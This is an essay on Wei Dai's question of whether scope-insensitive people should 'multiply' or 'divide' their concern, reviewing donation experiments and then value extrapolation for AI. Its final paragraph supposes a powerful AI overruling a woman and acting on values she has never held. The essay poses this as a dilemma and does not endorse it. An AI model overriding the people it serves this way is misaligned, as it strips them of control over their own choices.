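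Both were guessing how a hundred people would choose. But even if mlsbt was right that few would choose D, it wouldn't follow that many would choose M. The milder setting that mlsbt expected people to accept would greatly increase their concern for strangers, but they could still care more about their friends and families than about everyone else combined.

### Does anyone have to choose?

Some readers thought Wei Dai was asking the wrong question, because he described both corrections as changes to feelings. They thought that only decisions have to scale with the number of people affected, and that emotions are tools. One LessWrong reader advised feeling good about helping, and not feeling guilty or painfully sad about the rest of the world's suffering unless that helps you keep going. Another, who cared about the Knox case, found that thinking about Knox and her co-defendant made it easier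 to care about injustice in general.

Even so, a decision needs a weight per person, and people tend to get one from their feelings about a single case. Daniel, the man with the oiled birds, imagines one bird struggling towards him on a beach and decides that saving it is worth three minutes or $3. He then multiplies and finds that his concern for all the birds amounts to two months' work or $50,000. Although he no longer trusts his feelings about thousands of birds, this total still depends on how he feels about one.

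Other readers asked why everybody should make the same correction. One suggested that we divide labour instead, arguing that people's "moral tastes" differ but overlap enough for them to cooperate even if each works on what they care about. Another thought that Wei Dai and Yudkowsky might be unusually bothered by inconsistency, and saw no general reason to change one's emotions to remove it.

Wei Dai wrote that the two corrections can't both be right. Whether that is true depends on what makes an answer right. If it depends only on a person's values, Yudkowsky may be right to multiply and somebody else may be right to divide, just as two people can be right to choose different careers. Singer and Chappell could not accept this, because Singer says it is wrong not to help when we could do so with little sacrifice, and Chappell thinks the reasons to care about strangers exist whether or not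 we notice them.

If the right answer does differ from person to person, lukeprog's second-order desire matters more, because it is evidence about what lukeprog values, even if it isn't evidence about anyone else's values. But people who feel strongly about the child and little about the million, and who have no settled wish about which feeling to keep, would still not know which correction was right for them.

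## Which would people choose if they thought it through?

Someone who doesn't know which of their feelings to trust could think about it for longer and see which one remains. Wei Dai's closing question complicates this, because values that come from not thinking things through may by now be part of who we are. More thought should remove a value that is merely an unnoticed error. But a nurse's devotion to the patients in front of her might depend on never comparing them with the millions she can't reach. She may not want to correct that error, and doing so might make her a different person.

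Psychologists have tried a small version of this. They draw people's attention to the inconsistency and measure how much they then give.

### Telling donors about the inconsistency

In *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic discussed a problem close to Wei Dai's four years before he posed his. People tend to give more to a victim with a name and a face than to victims described by statistics. The three psychologists wrote that there is no "correct" value of a life, so this tendency shows only that people care inconsistently, not that they give too much to identified victims or too little to statistical ones. The experiments were meant to find out whether people who learn of the inconsistency correct it by giving less to identified victims or more to statistical ones.

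The experimenters approached 121 people sitting alone in the student centre of a Pennsylvania university and paid each $5 to fill in an unrelated survey. Each person then received a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters showed Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave figures, such as the three million children short of food in Malawi. Half the people first read a short lesson explaining that specific individuals move us more than statistics do. Its example was Baby Jessica, who fell into a well in Texas and received over $700,000 from the public.

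Without the lesson, people gave an average of $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 to the statistical victims. With it, they gave $1.36 and $1.26. They became consistent almost entirely by giving Rokia less, although they had enough money to raise the other gift to $2.83 instead. This is only a small move toward dividing, since a person who fully divided would have kept the $5.

The lesson said that people react "more" to individuals, which some readers might have taken to mean "too much". To check this, a second study of 99 people compared it with a version saying that people react less to statistics, and the wording made no significant difference. In a third study, 159 people received no lesson. Donations averaged $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 for the statistics alone, and $1.43 for Rokia with the statistics, so adding figures about other hungry people lowered donations even without the lesson.

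These donors had probably not discovered what they valued. In the first study, the lesson reduced donations but did not significantly change how upset, touched and sympathetic people said they felt. Small and colleagues suggest that people may have come to see their feelings as less relevant to the decision, which is different from deciding on reflection that a stranger matters less. The researchers also expected deliberation to increase generosity in other cases, for example towards people of another race or country, for whom we may feel little sympathy until we think about their situation.

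The original result may not be reliable either. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the test with hypothetical donations and found no extra generosity towards Rokia, the identified victim. Their estimate of the effect was zero to three decimal places, so there was no gap for the lesson to reduce.

A similar pattern did appear in Israel, where Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking, good and bad*, asked 245 students to pledge part of a 100-shekel raffle prize to either one child with cancer or eight. Students who received no further instructions pledged an average of 65 shekels to the one child and 39 to the eight. The one child's average fell to 50 when the researchers told students to rely only on rational considerations, and to 44 when students first rated how much four considerations, including the number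 of children, should matter. Neither exercise reliably raised the amount pledged to the eight, though the share of students willing to give the eight something rose from 73 to 95 per cent when they were told to be rational.

### One child beside seven

Yudkowsky's main example of scope insensitivity came from the work of Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, who tested it with real money in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005). In their study, 153 students at the Hebrew University, who had just earned 20 shekels each, could give some of it towards a treatment costing 1.5 million shekels. When the students saw names, ages and photographs, they gave an average of 10.7 shekels for a single child and 5.0 for a group of eight. Without those details, they gave 6.6 for the child and 8.2 for the group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

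Perhaps the students thought that eight families could raise the money more easily than one. In a follow-up, the psychologists made the treatment for eight children cost eight times as much, and 67 students still said they would give more for the single child.

These students had each seen only one request, so they had no inconsistency to notice. In a second experiment, with 185 students, some saw the single child and a group of seven others on the same page. The average gifts, in shekels, were:

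| What each student saw | To the one child | To the seven | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one child only | 9.50 | n/a | 9.50 |
| The seven only | n/a | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| Both, free to give to either or both | 2.45 | 3.04 | 5.49 |
| Both, free to give to only one | 2.29 | 5.29 | 7.58 |

The preference for the single child disappeared when students could split their money between the one child and the group of seven, and reversed when they had to choose. But the reversal doesn't show whether they were multiplying their concern for one child or dividing their concern for the group. Helping the seven cost no more than helping the one, so either approach would lead them to choose the seven.

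When students were free to split their money between an appeal for one child and an appeal for seven, 20 of the 37 who gave anything gave equal amounts to each. Anyone who gives all eight children the same weight should put everything towards the seven. The students may have been trying to be fair to the two appeals rather than to the eight children.

Students who saw both appeals also gave less in total than those who saw only the single child, which looks like another small step towards dividing. But the experiment could hardly have detected multiplying. A student who would give 9.50 shekels for one child would have to give 66.50 to multiply by seven, and very few students gave more than the 20 shekels they had just earned.

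In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (2024), Majumder, Tai and colleagues tested 2,003 Americans and failed to replicate a study from Kogut and Ritov's other 2005 paper. This makes the extra generosity towards a single identified child less certain, but the reversal in the table still stands because that study did not include the side-by-side comparison.

### Asking about one person first

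One technique instead leads people to give more to a group. In *Unit Asking*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) asked people to imagine that a kindergarten principal wanted money for Christmas gifts for 20 children from poor families. Some participants first wrote down how much they would give to one child. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Power of One*, they then offered almost twice as much for the 20 as people asked only about the group. The technique also raised real donations when a Chinese company collected money for 40 schoolchildren after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake.

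Later studies have also found this effect, though it was usually smaller. Simmons (2013) repeated the kindergarten study twice in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations* and found effects of 0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.88 in the original. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) studied 984 Americans in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*. Participants offered about $90 for the 20 children if they had first considered one child, and $47 otherwise.

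This is a move towards multiplying, because people keep their answer about one child and raise their answer about the group, though not very far. In the original study, people offered about as much for one child as others did for all 20, so a person who multiplied should have offered twenty times as much for the group, not twice as much.

Nor do they seem to be doing a smaller multiplication, since a larger group should then get more money. In four studies with 2,045 people, Maier, Caviola and colleagues found no evidence that it did (*Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, 2023). The question about one person gave donations a single boost, whatever the size of the group. A fifth study, with 537 people, used contingent valuation, like the bird survey, instead of asking for donations. In that study, answers rose with the number affected, whether or not people had first considered one person.

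A donor who has just offered $10 for one child can see that offering $10 for twenty looks strange, and can fix this by offering more for the twenty. The donor can do this without deciding whether $10 was the right amount for one child.

The technique can even backfire. Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues (2023), in *The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity*, had people imagine judging projects to deliver medicine in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for a disease spread by contaminated water. In the first two of three studies, people who had just judged a project for fewer patients, often only one, were less motivated to help the group in the next project. In the third study the usual boost returned, but only when the first patient belonged to the group. It is hard to believe that a person's considered concern for strangers depends on whether they were first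 asked about a member of the group.

### Extrapolating a person who has not decided

The closing question of Wei Dai's 2010 post is a problem for anyone who wants to act on extrapolated values, meaning the values a person would hold after learning more and thinking longer. The best-known proposal for acting on such values is about AI, which the post does not mention.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely powerful AI work out what humanity would want if "we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on the wishes that people would then share. He did not want the AI's programmers to write their own moral views into it. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should give him box B.

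Fred is wrong about a fact, and we can learn what he would want by correcting his mistake. A scope-insensitive person can know exactly how many people are starving and still have two conflicting responses. More facts won't resolve the conflict, so the AI has to predict how the person would resolve it, and that may depend on where the person starts.

Suppose the AI simulates the same woman twice. In the first simulation, she starts with Singer's drowning child argument, is convinced, and begins giving away much of her income. When she later learns about scope insensitivity, she concludes that her weak response to millions of people is the error, because she has already rejected that response once.

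In the second simulation, she first notices that she has followed one prisoner's trial for months but forgot a famine within a day. The trial now seems to her a distraction, and she stops caring about such cases. When she later reads about the drowning child, she sees her strong reaction as another example of a vivid story misleading her. Both versions of her end up informed and consistent, and each can explain where the other went wrong.

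The donor experiments are weak evidence about anyone's final values, but they show that order and presentation can push people in opposite directions. Donors gave more to a group of kindergarten children if they first thought about one child, whereas donors who saw Rokia along with the statistics gave her less.

Other accidents affect the result too. When we multiply, the result depends on whose case we start from. Kogut and Ritov's students gave about 60 per cent more for a single child with a name and a photograph than for one without. When we divide, it depends on how many people we think exist. Someone who divided a fixed amount of concern in 1960, when there were about three billion people, would have given each stranger more than twice the weight they would get today. If that person divides again as the population grows, each stranger comes to matter less merely because others have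 been born. They could fix the weight permanently, but then it would depend on the year they happened to choose it.

Yudkowsky anticipated that extrapolations might diverge, and wanted the AI to act only where they agree. Both versions of the woman would spend a fixed charity budget the same way, so the AI would still have some guidance here. But they disagree about how much she should sacrifice for strangers, so the AI would have no guidance on that question.

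### Whose values, and which errors?

In December 2009, a few weeks before "Shut Up and Divide?", Wei Dai published "A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences" on LessWrong. He offered it as a test for anyone who proposes to extract a person's true preferences. The model is an imaginary agent with two parts. The master, which stands for the unconscious mind, wants health, sex, status and power. It can't act directly, but it can reward the slave with pleasure, punish it with pain, and change what the slave wants. The slave, which stands for the conscious mind, controls everything the agent says and does but doesn't know the master exists.

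A slave of this kind might love number theory for its own sake because the master has calculated that mathematics will bring status. If circumstances change, the slave may suddenly decide that mathematics is a waste of time and take up politics and philanthropy. It may sincerely seek power for altruistic reasons, then lose interest in altruism once it has the power.

Wei Dai asked whose preferences we should extract from such an agent. If we treat it as a whole, the master's goals look like the real ones and the slave's altruism is only a means to them. We might prefer the slave's values because the slave is the conscious part, but those values keep changing, so the result depends on when we extract them. Wei Dai also considered a compromise between the two, but wasn't sure what would justify one.

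Under this model, scope insensitivity also might not be a mistake from the master's point of view. A master that wants status has good reason to make the slave care about a child the neighbours can see, but little reason to make it care a million times more about a million people nobody nearby will ever meet. If the slave discovered the inconsistency, it would have to decide what to do about a pattern that served the master's purposes rather than its own.

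An AI can't avoid these questions by inferring what people want from their behaviour alone. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can't separate a person's values from their biases. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns values into behaviour and includes the person's biases. Together, p and R explain the person's behaviour when p(R) = π, where π is what the person would do in every situation. But for any R, we can choose a p that makes this true.

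For example, suppose a donor gives $10 to save one child and $10 to save eight. At least three explanations fit:

| What the donor values | How the donor decides |
|---|---|
| Having helped, regardless of the number | Without error |
| Each child at $10 | Undervalues the group by a factor of eight |
| Each child at $1.25 | Overvalues the single child by a factor of eight |

An AI that accepted the first explanation would leave the donor's scope insensitivity alone. If it accepted the second, it would multiply on the donor's behalf, and if it accepted the third, it would divide. Watching the donor give to more groups wouldn't help the AI choose among the explanations, because each can be extended to cover the new gifts.

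Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour isn't enough to work out what they want either, because some absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. One is that people are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do. Another is that they want the exact opposite and are perfectly bad at getting it. To rule these out, an observer has to assume something about which behaviour counts as an error, and can't derive that assumption from the behaviour itself.

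People make such assumptions about one another constantly. When a chess player leaves her queen undefended, we call it a blunder and don't conclude that she wanted to lose. We can do this because nearly everyone, including the player, would judge the move the same way. People don't agree like this about the child and the million, and a scope-insensitive donor may not know which of their own responses to call a mistake. We could ask the donor to think about it and accept whatever they say, but their answer may depend on what they think about first, as the woman's did.

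Even an AI with the right account of human error would face the second half of Wei Dai's question. Suppose it tells the woman that, on reflection, she would give away everything beyond the necessities, or that she would leave the child in the pond. She may well find either horrifying. If the AI lets her refuse, she keeps her scope insensitivity because she is used to it. If it overrules her, it acts for her on values she has never held and doesn't want.
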